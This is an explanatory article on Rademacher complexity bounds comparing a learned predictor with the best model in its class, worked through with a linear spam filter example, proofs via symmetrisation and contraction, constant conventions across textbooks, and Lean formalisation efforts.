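# Rademacher complexity bounds and the comparison of a learned predictor with the best model in its class

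## What does it mean to compare a learned predictor with the best model in a class?

Statistical learning theory studies when a model fitted to a sample of data will also do well on new data. One of its standard results compares the trained model with the best model in the same set of candidates. With high probability, the gap between the two is at most the sum of two terms. One term depends only on the sample size, the range of the loss and the confidence level. The other is proportional to the Rademacher complexity of the set, which measures how well its members can match random noise.

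The work behind this result began with Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who in 1971 studied when observed frequencies come close to true probabilities for a whole collection of events at once. Their approach led to bounds that depend on one fixed number for each set of candidate predictors, its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. Around 2001 Koltchinskii, and then Bartlett and Mendelson in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002), turned to complexity measures that depend on the data and can be estimated from the training sample.

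### A spam filter and its risk

The example here is a linear spam filter. Each email is represented by a list of numbers x, such as how often certain words occur, and has a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate message. The filter multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, f(x) = w·x. It marks the email as spam if the score is positive, and a score far from zero indicates high confidence.

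A loss function turns a score and a label into a penalty. The filter here uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). For a spam email, the loss is about 0.13 at a score of 2, 0.69 at a score of 0, and 2.13 at a score of −2. The Lipschitz constant L of a loss is the most the loss can change per unit change in the score. Between the scores 2 and −2, the logistic loss changes by 2 over a distance of 4, an average rate of one half. Its slope is steeper where the filter is confidently wrong but never exceeds 1, so L = 1. A loss that counts mistakes has no finite L when the filter outputs scores, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses zero.

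The risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh email from the data distribution. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n training emails:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here ℓ is the loss. The theory assumes that the training emails are independent draws from the same distribution as the future ones. In the course notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, Sutherland (2025) describes this assumption as usual but "definitely not always true". It fails when spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

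The function class F is the set of predictors that training may choose from. For the spam filter, let F be all linear scores whose weight vector has at most a certain length. Empirical risk minimisation picks a member f̂ with the smallest empirical risk. The best-in-class risk is the infimum of the expected loss R(f) over F. If some member f* attains the infimum, it is also the minimum. Finding f* would require knowing the distribution, so f* is used only for comparison.

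A learned predictor is compared with the best model in its class because zero error is often unattainable. In spam filtering, for example, some training emails may be mislabeled, and there may be no weighting of word counts that separates spam from legitimate mail. For such cases, Brown University's course slides *Rademacher Complexity* relax the goal to finding a member of the class whose error is within some ε of the lowest error in the class.

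### Why the training loss of the chosen filter is too low

For a filter f fixed in advance, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of R(f), and by the law of large numbers it approaches R(f) as n grows. Neither property is guaranteed when the filter is chosen by its training loss. Suppose that 1,000 filters each guess at random, independently of one another, on ten training emails. Each has a true error rate of one half, but the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62 per cent. If one does, choosing by training error will select a filter with a perfect training record.

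A short chain of inequalities shows that the bias always points the same way on average. With E for the expected value over training samples,

E R̂(f̂) ≤ E R̂(f*) = R(f*) ≤ E R(f̂)

The first step holds because f̂ has the smallest training loss in the class, which includes f*. The equality holds because f* does not depend on the sample. The last step holds because no member of the class has a lower risk than f*. The selected filter's training loss is therefore, on average, no higher than the best-in-class risk, and its true risk is no lower than the best-in-class risk.

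How wide the bias is depends on how much choice the class offers. Lecture slides from Seoul National University (2025) take the extreme case, in which the class contains every possible classifier. Empirical risk minimisation is then easy, since a classifier that memorises the training labels has zero training error. It need not have learned anything about other emails. Sutherland gives an example with numbers, in which polynomials of rising degree fit a small set of noisy points from a cubic curve:

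| Degree of polynomial | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 3.08 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 778,473.09 |

The errors are mean squared errors. At degree 0 the test error is lower than the training error. This can happen because the bias holds only on average, and when the class is small, chance can outweigh it in a single sample.

### Excess risk and approximation error

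The total error of the learned filter is the distance between its risk and the lowest risk that any predictor could have. That lowest risk is usually above zero, because two people can receive the same email and disagree about whether it is spam. The total error splits into two parts:

R(f̂) − R_min = [R(f̂) − inf R(f)] + [inf R(f) − R_min]

In this formula, R_min is the lowest risk of any predictor, and the infimum is over F. The first bracket is the excess risk, which arises because we have only n emails with which to choose a filter. The second is the approximation error, which arises because we consider only linear filters. Suppose the lowest possible risk is 0.10, the best linear filter has a risk of 0.25, and the learned one has a risk of 0.31. The excess risk is then 0.06 and the approximation error is 0.15. More training emails would reduce the excess risk but not the approximation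 error.

The Rademacher bound controls the excess risk but not the approximation error. Bousquet points out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that only the excess risk depends on the sample. The approximation error depends on the class and the distribution, and estimating it requires separate knowledge of the problem.

Textbooks name these quantities differently. Kandasamy, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, measures excess risk against the best predictor in the class. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, measures it against the best of all predictors, so Bach's excess risk is the whole sum. Sutherland calls the first bracket the estimation error and the sum the excess error. Rosasco, in *Learning bounds for ERM*, calls the second bracket the irreducible error, a name that elsewhere usually means R_min itself.

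### Fitting random signs

The bound needs a number for how much choice the class offers. Counting members will not do, because there are infinitely many weight vectors and most of them score the training emails in much the same way as some other one. Rademacher complexity measures instead how well the class can fit labels that contain no information:

Rad_n(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ]

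The σ_i are independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. To estimate the complexity of the class of spam filters, we take n emails, ignore their labels, and assign each email a random sign. We then find the filter f in the class with the largest average of σ_i f(x_i), which is the one whose scores agree best with the signs. The complexity is the long-run average of this largest value over new signs and new emails.

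A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity 0. Each random sign is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the average product of the signs and the function's values is 0 in expectation.

Now suppose there are four emails and the class contains two functions, one that outputs +1 for every email and one that outputs −1 for every email. The better function is the one that agrees with the majority of the signs.

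| Signs equal to +1, out of four | Probability | Largest average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2/16 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 8/16 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 |

The expected value is 2/16 × 1 + 8/16 × 0.5 = 0.375. For functions with outputs of ±1, this means the best member of the class matches a fraction (1 + 0.375)/2 of the signs on average, or about 69 per cent, while a function fixed beforehand would match 50 per cent. With 100 emails instead of four, the complexity falls to about 0.08, because a long run of coin tosses seldom has a large majority of heads or tails.

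Finally, suppose the emails are all distinct and the class contains a function for every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample. This class includes the memorising classifier. Whatever the coins show, some function in it matches them exactly, so the largest average is always 1. The complexity is therefore 1, and more emails do not reduce it.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use a thought experiment to explain why a test with meaningless labels bears on real spam. They split the sample at random into a training half and a test half, and subtract a filter's average loss on one half from its average loss on the other. The random split gives each email's loss a plus or minus sign in this difference. A filter that makes the difference large does well on one half of the emails and badly on the other, which is what overfitting amounts to. A class that cannot follow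 random signs contains no such filter.

Sources define Rademacher complexity differently, so the constants in their bounds differ too. Bartlett and Mendelson use a factor of 2/n where the formula above has 1/n, and they take the absolute value of the sum. Under their definition, even a class containing only the function that always outputs +1 has a complexity of 0.75 on four emails. *Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2025) describes the version without the absolute value as more common today.

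### The guarantee, and a different bound that resembles it

Let B be the loss range, the largest possible loss minus the smallest. If the spam filter's scores stay between −5 and 5, the logistic loss runs from about 0.007 to 5.007 and B = 5. Choose a small probability of failure δ, such as 0.05. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training emails,

R(f̂) ≤ inf R(f) + 2L·Rad_n(F) + B·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

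The expected loss of the learned filter exceeds that of the best filter in the class by at most twice the Lipschitz constant L times the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size. L appears because the complexity is a property of the scores, while the risk is an average of losses. When the loss changes slowly with the score, the class's flexibility has less effect on the loss. The proof swaps examples between two samples, as in the thought experiment above.

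People often confuse this best-in-class bound with another one, the training-loss bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2L·Rad_n(F) + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The two bounds have the same complexity term and nearly the same last term, but they start from different quantities. The training-loss bound starts from the empirical risk, which is known after training, so a bound on the complexity is enough to give a number for the risk. If the filter's training loss is 0.20 and the other two terms add up to 0.10, its risk is at most 0.30. The best-in-class bound starts from the lowest risk in the class, which is unknown. It shows only that the filter's risk is at most about 0.10 higher than that of the best linear filter, which might itself be poor.

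The two bounds also cover different predictors. The training-loss bound holds for every member of the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. This is much stronger than closeness for each filter separately, and it lets us apply the bound to a filter chosen after looking at the data. The bound covers a filter from a training run that stopped early, or one written by hand, as long as the filter belongs to F. The best-in-class bound covers only f̂. If training stops with an empirical risk 0.03 above the minimum, the right-hand side of that bound grows by 0.03.

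Suppose the labels in the spam data are coin tosses, unrelated to the emails. The best linear filter then gives every email a score of 0 and has a risk of ln 2, about 0.69. With enough emails, the learned filter's risk comes close to that, and the best-in-class bound correctly guarantees a small excess risk even though the filter is useless. The filter's training loss will also be near 0.69, so the training-loss bound does not guarantee a low risk.

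Now take the class of all sign patterns and count mistakes instead of using the logistic loss. The loss changes by 1 when the output moves by 2, from −1 to +1, so L = 1/2 on these outputs. The memorising classifier has a training error of zero, and the complexity term is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1. The training-loss bound on the error rate is therefore above 1. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no lower than a limit that holds trivially.

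## How is the guarantee derived?

The best-in-class bound compares R(f̂) with R(f*), and nobody can compute either of them. The proof connects them through the training losses of the two filters. Suppose for now that some f* in the class attains the lowest risk. Adding and subtracting both training losses gives

R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f*)] + [R̂(f*) − R(f*)]

The first bracket is the generalisation gap of the learned filter. The second is the difference in training loss between the two filters, which is never positive because f̂ has the lowest training loss in a class that includes f*. The third is the sampling error of the best filter, the amount by which its training loss exceeds its risk.

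In the earlier example, the learned filter had a risk of 0.31 and the best linear filter had a risk of 0.25. Suppose their training losses are 0.22 and 0.26. The generalisation gap is then 0.09, the difference in training loss is −0.04 and the sampling error is 0.01. These add up to the excess risk of 0.06. The proof replaces the −0.04 with 0 and finds upper bounds for the other two numbers.

### One fixed filter and one chosen filter

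The sampling error of f* needs only Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Take n independent quantities that each lie in an interval of length B. The probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/B²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R̂(f*) ≤ R(f*) + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The inequality applies regardless of the size of the class because f* depends on the distribution, not on the sample, so its losses on the n training emails are independent.

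The same argument fails for f̂. Dekel and Huang (2011), in *Infinite Hypothesis Classes*, explain that f* is a deterministic function while f̂ is a random one that depends on the sample. If we replace one training email, training may pick a different filter, which changes the losses on all the other emails too. For any single one of the 1,000 guessing filters from earlier, each with an error rate of one half, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a perfect record on ten emails to 0.7 per cent. For the filter with the best training record among the 1,000, the chance is about 62 per cent.

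The way around this is to bound the gap of every filter in the class at once. Let

G = sup over f in F of [R(f) − R̂(f)]

Whichever filter training picks, its generalisation gap is at most G. This bound may be loose, because the filter with the largest gap may be one that no training run would choose.

For a class with N members, Bach bounds the gaps by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each member separately. Each application fails with probability at most δ/N, so with probability at least 1 − δ none fails and every gap is below B·√(ln(N/δ)/(2n)). This bound depends on N only through its logarithm, but it is infinite for linear filters because there are infinitely many of them. The Rademacher argument does not count the members. It shows first that G is unlikely to be far above its expected value, and then that the expected value is small.

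### Why G stays close to its expected value

Suppose we replace one training email with another. Each filter's training loss is an average of n losses, and only one of these changes, by at most B, so the average changes by at most B/n. Every gap in the class therefore changes by at most B/n, and so does the largest gap, G. With 10,000 emails and a loss range of 5, replacing one email changes G by at most 0.0005.

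McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, turns this insensitivity into a probability. Let g be any function of n independent inputs such that changing the i-th input alone changes g by at most c_i. Then

P(g − E g ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ_i c_i²)

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which g is an average. For G, every c_i equals B/n, so the sum of squares is B²/n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

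G ≤ E G + B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Sutherland proves McDiarmid's inequality by revealing the inputs, here the emails, one at a time. Before any email is known, the best prediction of G is its expected value. After i emails, the prediction is the average of G over all possible values of the remaining emails, and after the last email it is G itself. Each new email changes the prediction by a random amount that has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c_i. The interval is this short because the emails are independent, so learning one does not change the distribution of the rest.

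A result called Hoeffding's lemma states that a step D of this kind satisfies E exp(λD) ≤ exp(λ²c_i²/8) for every λ. Multiplying the factors for all n steps gives

E exp(λ(G − E G)) ≤ exp(λ² Σ_i c_i² / 8)

Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that G − E G is at least t by exp(−λt + λ² Σ_i c_i²/8) for every positive λ. This expression is smallest at λ = 4t/Σ_i c_i², which gives McDiarmid's bound.

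The extra term for G is the same one that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single filter. A richer class can raise the expected value of G, but the bound on how far G rises above that value stays the same.

### Symmetrisation with a ghost sample

The expected value of G still involves the risk R(f), which depends on the unknown distribution. Symmetrisation replaces the risk with random signs. Let z be an email together with its label, and let h(z) be the loss of a filter f on z. Each filter has its own function h, and the set H of these functions is the loss class.

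The proof introduces a second set of n labelled emails, z'_1 to z'_n, drawn independently from the same distribution as the training emails. Nobody collects these emails. They exist only in the argument, and for this reason textbooks call them a ghost sample. The risk of a filter is its expected average loss on the ghost sample, so G compares an expected average with an actual one. The derivation then takes four lines:

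E G ≤ E sup_h (1/n) Σ_i [h(z'_i) − h(z_i)]

= E sup_h (1/n) Σ_i σ_i [h(z'_i) − h(z_i)]

≤ E sup_h (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(z'_i) + E sup_h (1/n) Σ_i (−σ_i) h(z_i)

= 2 Rad_n(H)

The first line moves the expectation over the ghost sample outside the supremum. This can only increase the value, because the worst filter can then be chosen separately for each ghost sample instead of once for their average.

The second line introduces the random signs. The emails z_i and z'_i come from the same distribution, so swapping them produces an equally likely pair of samples. The swap also reverses the sign of the i-th difference. We can therefore toss a coin for each i and swap the pair if it lands tails, without changing the expected value.

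The third line splits the supremum of a sum into a sum of two suprema, one for each sample. Since −σ_i has the same distribution as σ_i, the two suprema have the same expected value, which is the Rademacher complexity of the loss class. The factor 2 in the guarantee comes from having two samples.

The split can make the bound much looser. Suppose the class has two filters, one with a loss of 0 on every email and the other with a loss of 1. Each filter's training loss equals its risk, so G is 0 whatever the sample. But on four emails the complexity of this loss class is 0.1875, and symmetrisation gives an upper limit of 0.375. Every difference h(z'_i) − h(z_i) was 0 before the split, but afterwards each supremum can use a different filter, so the two terms no longer cancel.

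### Contraction: from losses to scores

What remains is to replace the complexity of the losses by the complexity of the scores. On the i-th training email, the loss is a function φ_i of the score, and this function depends on the label. For a spam email the logistic loss falls as the score rises, and for a legitimate one it rises. In both cases it changes by at most L per unit of score. The contraction lemma states that for any fixed set of emails

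E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σ_i σ_i φ_i(f(x_i)) ≤ L · E_σ sup_f (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i)

where E_σ is the average over the signs alone. *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* (2014) traces the principle to a 1991 book by Ledoux and Talagrand, and the form of its own lemma to a 2003 paper by Meir and Zhang.

The proof removes the functions φ_i one at a time. Hold the signs σ_2 to σ_n fixed, and let A(f) be the part of the sum that comes from emails 2 to n. The sign σ_1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so averaging over it gives

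½ sup_f [φ_1(f(x_1)) + A(f)] + ½ sup_g [−φ_1(g(x_1)) + A(g)]

= ½ sup_{f,g} [φ_1(f(x_1)) − φ_1(g(x_1)) + A(f) + A(g)]

The two losses differ by at most L times |f(x_1) − g(x_1)|. Swapping f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so we may always name the two filters so that f gives the higher score, and drop the absolute value. The expression is therefore at most

½ sup_f [L f(x_1) + A(f)] + ½ sup_g [−L g(x_1) + A(g)]

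This is the expression we would have started with if the first email had contributed L f(x_1) instead of φ_1(f(x_1)). The argument holds for any A, so we can repeat it for each remaining email. Each email then contributes L times its score, and L factors out.

The proof of the contraction lemma uses only the randomness of the signs. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes contraction, which holds for every individual sample, from symmetrisation, which concerns the average over samples. Averaging the lemma's inequality over samples gives Rad_n(H) ≤ L·Rad_n(F). The right-hand side does not depend on the labels, so one could estimate the complexity of the spam filters from unlabelled emails.

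In this form the lemma covers only filters that output a single score. A program that sorts mail into ten folders produces ten scores per email, and the loss depends on all of them. *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (2016) extends the lemma to this case. The extended version uses a separate random variable for each score of each email, instead of one sign per email, and multiplies the bound by an additional constant.

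### Putting the pieces together

We now allow a failure probability of δ/2 for the bound on G and δ/2 for the sampling error of f*. This gives three inequalities:

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + 2L·Rad_n(F) + B·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*)

R̂(f*) ≤ R(f*) + B·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The middle inequality always holds, and the other two hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Chaining them adds the two square-root terms, and 2B·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) is the same as B·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). The result is the guarantee:

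R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 2L·Rad_n(F) + B·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

On average over training samples, the bound is simpler. The sampling error of f* has an expected value of exactly zero, and the expected gap of f̂ is at most E G. So

E R(f̂) ≤ R(f*) + 2L·Rad_n(F)

Bounding the expected excess risk requires neither Hoeffding's nor McDiarmid's inequality, and the last term vanishes, but we learn less about any single training run. An expected excess risk of 0.05 could mean an excess risk of 0.05 in every run, or 0 in nineteen runs out of twenty and 1 in the other.

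### Why other texts have different constants

Many lecture notes have 4L where the bound above has 2L. Their proofs bound both the generalisation gap of f̂ and the sampling error of f* by the largest deviation in the class:

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 2 sup over f in F of |R(f) − R̂(f)|

A two-sided bound must control the whole class in both directions, since a training loss may lie below the risk or above it, and each direction adds 2L·Rad_n(F). Bounding the excess risk takes only one of these terms, because f* is a single fixed filter. Bach's notes contain both versions of the argument, with two suprema in the decomposition but the factor 2 in the final bound on the expected risk. A two-sided bound is still useful for other purposes, such as confirming that a filter a team rejected for a high training loss was not in fact a good one.

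Theorem 7 of Bartlett and Mendelson also has a complexity term written as 2L times the Rademacher complexity, but it is a different quantity from the one above. It belongs to a training-loss bound, and their definition of the complexity includes the factor 2/n and an absolute value. Symmetrisation adds no further factor because the 2 is already in the definition. The 2 in front of L comes from contraction, which gives a factor of 2L instead of L when the complexity has an absolute value.

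The version with absolute values also requires that φ(0) = 0. Without this condition the lemma would be false: if φ always equals 1, its Lipschitz constant is 0, so the lemma would imply a complexity of 0, but this constant function had a complexity of 0.75 on four emails in the earlier example. Their proof gets around the condition by subtracting the loss at a score of 0 from each loss. *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Revenue Optimization in Second-Price Auctions with Reserve* (2013) gives a separate proof of the lemma, with a factor of just L because its definition of complexity has no absolute value.

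The table converts three conventions into the units used here. The last row assumes that the class contains the negative of each of its members, as the class of linear filters does. Otherwise, 4L is a minimum.

| Source | Factor in definition | Absolute value | From symmetrisation | From contraction | Penalty in units of Rad_n(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland; Bach | 1/n | no | 2 | L | 2L |
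| Dekel and Huang | 2/n | no | 1 | L | 2L |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 2/n | yes | 1 | 2L | 4L |

Dekel and Huang state their bound for the loss class, so the L in their row comes from applying the contraction lemma afterwards. With four emails and a class containing only the constant functions +1 and −1, the penalty is 0.75L in the first two rows and 1.5L in the third.

The last term varies too. Bach measures the loss by its largest absolute value instead of its range. For a logistic loss between 0.007 and 5.007, this gives about 10/n as the most one email can shift G, when the true limit is 5/n, so the square-root term doubles.

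### What each premise does

The proof uses independence in Hoeffding's inequality, in McDiarmid's inequality and in the swapping of real and ghost emails. If a training set of 10,000 emails consists of 100 independent spam campaigns and newsletters, each with 100 identical copies, the training loss is an average over only 100 independent draws. For B = 5 and δ = 0.05, the last term of the guarantee is 1.36 with the correct n = 100, compared with 0.14 for n = 10,000. The complexity must also be computed for 100 emails. Duplicates are easy to detect, but campaigns that reuse a template with small changes cause much the same problem and are harder to find.

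The ghost emails stand in for future mail, so if spammers change their habits, the bound holds only for mail like last year's.

In transductive learning, the learner receives a fixed collection of emails with labels for a random part of it, and has to label the rest. Because the labelled emails are drawn without replacement, they are not independent. *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications* proves a version of contraction for this setting, using random signs adapted to it.

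Only the two concentration inequalities need the loss to be bounded. If the weight vector has length at most W and every email vector has length at most C, then no score exceeds WC in absolute value, so the logistic loss has a finite range. Without a limit on the email vectors, one enormous message could have a loss of a million and shift the training loss by 100 even among 10,000 emails. McDiarmid's inequality requires finite c_i, so it would no longer apply. The bound on the expected risk would still hold, since Bach's version for linear predictors assumes only that the average squared length of the input vectors is finite.

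The class must be fixed before anyone looks at the training data. Suppose we instead train a filter and then define the class as that filter alone. A class with one member has complexity 0, so if the filter memorises 10,000 emails without error, the training-loss bound would limit its error rate to about 1 per cent at δ = 0.05, although it may be no better than guessing on new mail. The proof fails in two places. Replacing one email now changes the class as well as the losses, so G can change by more than B/n. Swapping real and ghost emails also changes the set of filters over which the supremum is taken.

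In practice, developers often let the training data influence their choice of class. A developer might look through the training emails for the 50 words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and then fit a linear filter on those words. The bound should then use the class of linear filters on any 50 words the developer could have picked, which is much larger than the class of filters on the 50 chosen words. There are bounds for classes that depend on the data, but they need a further argument.

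We can use the training data to measure the complexity of a class fixed in advance. The empirical Rademacher complexity averages over the signs but keeps the training emails unchanged. It too changes little when we replace one email, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is close to its expected value. When Dekel and Huang substitute it for that expected value in the training-loss bound, the last term triples and the failure probability rises from δ to 2δ. Bartlett and Mendelson show that even a single draw of the signs gives a good estimate if we can find the function in the class that best fits those signs, but they note that this search is hard for the classes of practical interest.

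Exact minimisation makes the difference in training loss non-positive. If training stops ε above the minimum, the guarantee grows by ε, as it did by 0.03 in the earlier example. Collecting more emails does not remove this optimisation error. For linear filters with the logistic loss, the minimisation problem is convex, and a training algorithm can certify how far it is from the minimum. Neural networks generally have no such certificate, but since the logistic loss is never negative, ε cannot exceed the training loss. A network with a training loss of 0.001 is therefore within 0.001 of the minimum, regardless of how it was trained.

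Finally, the class may have no best member. For example, if it contains all weight vectors of length strictly less than 1, a vector of length exactly 1, which is outside the class, may have the lowest risk. The proof requires only that f* be a fixed member of the class, so, as Sutherland notes, the comparison filter is arbitrary. We can therefore choose a filter whose risk is within η of the infimum, which adds η to the right side of the guarantee. The new bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for each η > 0, and letting η shrink to zero gives the bound with the infimum itself.

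### What computers have checked

Textbook proofs of this kind skip some details, including whether G has a probability distribution. G is a supremum over infinitely many filters, and such a supremum need not be a random variable. Linear filters avoid this problem because the countably many filters with rational weights come arbitrarily close to all the others. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) gives the general condition that some countable part of the class must yield the same suprema as the whole class.

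Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results already checked. In 2025 Sho Sonoda, Kasaura, Mizuno and colleagues used it to formalise the generalisation bound based on Rademacher complexity, including Hoeffding's lemma, McDiarmid's inequality and symmetrisation. The Lean proof establishes that the bound follows from its assumptions, but Lean cannot check whether a particular collection of emails consists of independent draws.

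Reservoir's *FoML* (2026), an entry in the Lean package index, dates the library's current release to 24 September 2026. According to the project description, Reservoir's *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, the library now reduces separable classes to countable ones, which settles whether G is a random variable. It now also contains bounds for linear predictors with limited weights, and high-probability bounds on the excess risk of exact and approximate minimisers.

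The contraction step is the least complete part. The library proves it only for finite classes, and its developers list the extension to broader classes as future work. The step from 2·Rad_n(H) to 2L·Rad_n(F) is therefore not yet machine-checked there for the full set of linear filters with the logistic loss. The gap is modest, since the standard argument extends the result from finite to countable classes by taking limits. Another Lean library, Reservoir's *FormalSLT* by Robert Sneiderman, also contains symmetrisation and contraction, along with excess-risk bounds for classifiers under the loss that counts mistakes.

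In a third project, *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) object that the 2025 formalisation controls deviations over the entire class, which leads to loose rates. Their library covers a sharper method that considers only the functions close to the best one, and applies it to least-squares regression. It has about 30,000 lines of Lean and took about 500 hours of supervised work. The researchers planned the proofs, and Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote most of the formal steps.

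## How large are the terms for actual models and losses?

We can compute the last term of the guarantee directly from the loss range B, the failure probability δ and the number of emails n. The Rademacher complexity is harder to compute because it averages over every possible assignment of signs. For several common classes, a short calculation gives an upper bound, which is enough for the guarantee.

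### A finite list of filters

Suppose the class contains N filters with outputs between −1 and 1, and let S_f be the average of σ_i f(x_i) over the n emails. For any one filter, Hoeffding's lemma gives E exp(λS_f) ≤ exp(λ²/(2n)). The exponential of the largest S_f is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so

exp(λ E max S_f) ≤ E exp(λ max S_f) ≤ N exp(λ²/(2n))

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that E max S_f is at most (ln N)/λ + λ/(2n). This is smallest at λ = √(2n ln N), which gives

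Rad_n(F) ≤ √(2 ln N / n)

For the 1,000 guessing filters from earlier, the limit is 0.037 on 10,000 emails. On ten emails it is 1.18, which is useless because the complexity of such a class never exceeds 1. Squaring the size of the class to a million filters raises the limit on 10,000 emails only to 0.053, a factor of √2. The limit can exceed the true complexity, as it does for the two constant filters on four emails, where the limit is 0.59 and the true complexity was 0.375.

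### Linear filters

Now let F be all linear filters whose weight vector has length at most W, and suppose that no email vector is longer than X. For given signs, the best filter has the largest inner product with the signed sum Σ_i σ_i x_i. Its weight vector therefore points in the same direction as that sum and has length W. This gives

Rad_n(F) = (W/n) E‖Σ_i σ_i x_i‖ ≤ (W/n) √(E Σ_i ‖x_i‖²) ≤ WX/√n

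The first inequality holds because the average length of a vector is at most the square root of its average squared length. When we expand the squared length of the signed sum, each cross term contains a product σ_iσ_j that averages to zero, so only the n squared lengths remain. The signed sum is like a walk of n steps of length X in random directions, which ends about X√n from its start rather than nX. When all the email vectors have length X, the bound is at most √2 times the true complexity.

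The number of words in the vocabulary does not appear in the formula. Sutherland compares this result with one from an older technique, covering numbers. The older technique's result has an extra factor of about √(d ln n) for d input features, which is about 96 with 1,000 words and 10,000 emails. The number of words can still affect the bound through X, because an email vector can be as long as √d if each of its d features can be as large as 1.

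Limiting the sum of the absolute weights to W₁, instead of their length, gives a class known as the ℓ1 ball. Each filter in it is a weighted average of 2d extreme filters, which put the whole weight W₁ on one word with a plus or a minus sign. Bartlett and Mendelson show that adding all weighted averages to a class leaves its complexity unchanged. The finite-class formula with N = 2d therefore applies. If no feature exceeds X∞ in absolute value,

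Rad_n(F) ≤ W₁X∞ √(2 ln(2d)/n)

Which limit is smaller depends on how many words the filter needs. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words, each feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 otherwise, and no email has more than 400 different words, so X = 20. A filter with a weight of 1 on each of four words has W₁ = 4 and W = 2. With 10,000 emails, the limit is 0.19 for the ℓ1 ball containing this filter and 0.40 for the Euclidean ball. For a filter with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 words, the ℓ1 limit is 0.48 and the Euclidean limit is 0.20. Expanding the vocabulary tenfold would raise the ℓ1 limits by about 10 per cent.

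### Kernel and VC classes

A kernel K(x, x′) gives the inner product of two emails' feature vectors without listing the features, of which there may be infinitely many. Bandeira and colleagues show that the complexity of kernel functions with norm at most W is at most (W/n)√(Σ_i K(x_i, x_i)). The widely used Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, but K(x, x) = 1 for every x, so this bound is W/√n.

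The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, but W may need to be large. If the Gaussian kernel is so narrow that any two different emails have an inner product near zero, a function that matches arbitrary labels of ±1 on all n emails needs a norm of about √n. For 10,000 emails, W is then about 100 and the bound on the complexity is about 1, the same as for the memorising classifier.

For classifiers that output only +1 or −1, the classical measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v, the largest number of emails on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. On n ≥ v emails, a class of VC dimension v produces at most (en/v)^v patterns, where e is about 2.718. Applying the finite-class formula to these patterns gives a bound of √(2v ln(en/v)/n). Bartlett and Mendelson use a sharper argument that removes the logarithm and gives a bound of order √(v/n), with an unspecified constant.

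Linear classifiers on d features, without a constant term, have v = d. With 100 words as features and 10,000 emails, the limit on the complexity is 0.34. With 2,000 words it is above 1. For a loss that counts mistakes, 2L = 1, so in the 100-word example the training-loss bound adds 0.34 for the complexity and 0.012 for the last term. Younes (2025) proves an older bound by Vapnik in *Introduction to Machine Learning*. That bound depends directly on the number of patterns, and it adds 0.71 in the 100-word example.

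| Class | Upper limit on Rad_n(F) | Growth with the number of features d |
|---|---|---|
| N filters with outputs in [−1, 1] | √(2 ln N / n) | none |
| Linear, weight vector of length at most W | WX/√n | none, if X is fixed |
| Linear, absolute weights summing to at most W₁ | W₁X∞√(2 ln(2d)/n) | logarithmic |
| Kernel functions of norm at most W | (W/n)√(Σ_i K(x_i, x_i)) | none |
| Classifiers of VC dimension v | √(2v ln(en/v)/n) | about √d for linear classifiers |

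The linear rows differ because a classifier's output is always +1 or −1, even when the score is 0.0001. Shrinking all the weights reduces how strongly the scores can correlate with random signs but does not change any classification.

### Numbers for the spam filter

For the logistic loss, L = 1. With scores between −WX and WX, the loss range is

B = ln(1 + exp(WX)) − ln(1 + exp(−WX)) = WX

Both terms of the guarantee are therefore proportional to WX, and their sum is the form in Sutherland's notes:

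R(f̂) − inf R(f) ≤ (WX/√n) · (2 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))

The table takes X = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| W | n | Complexity term | Last term | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.272 | 0.472 |
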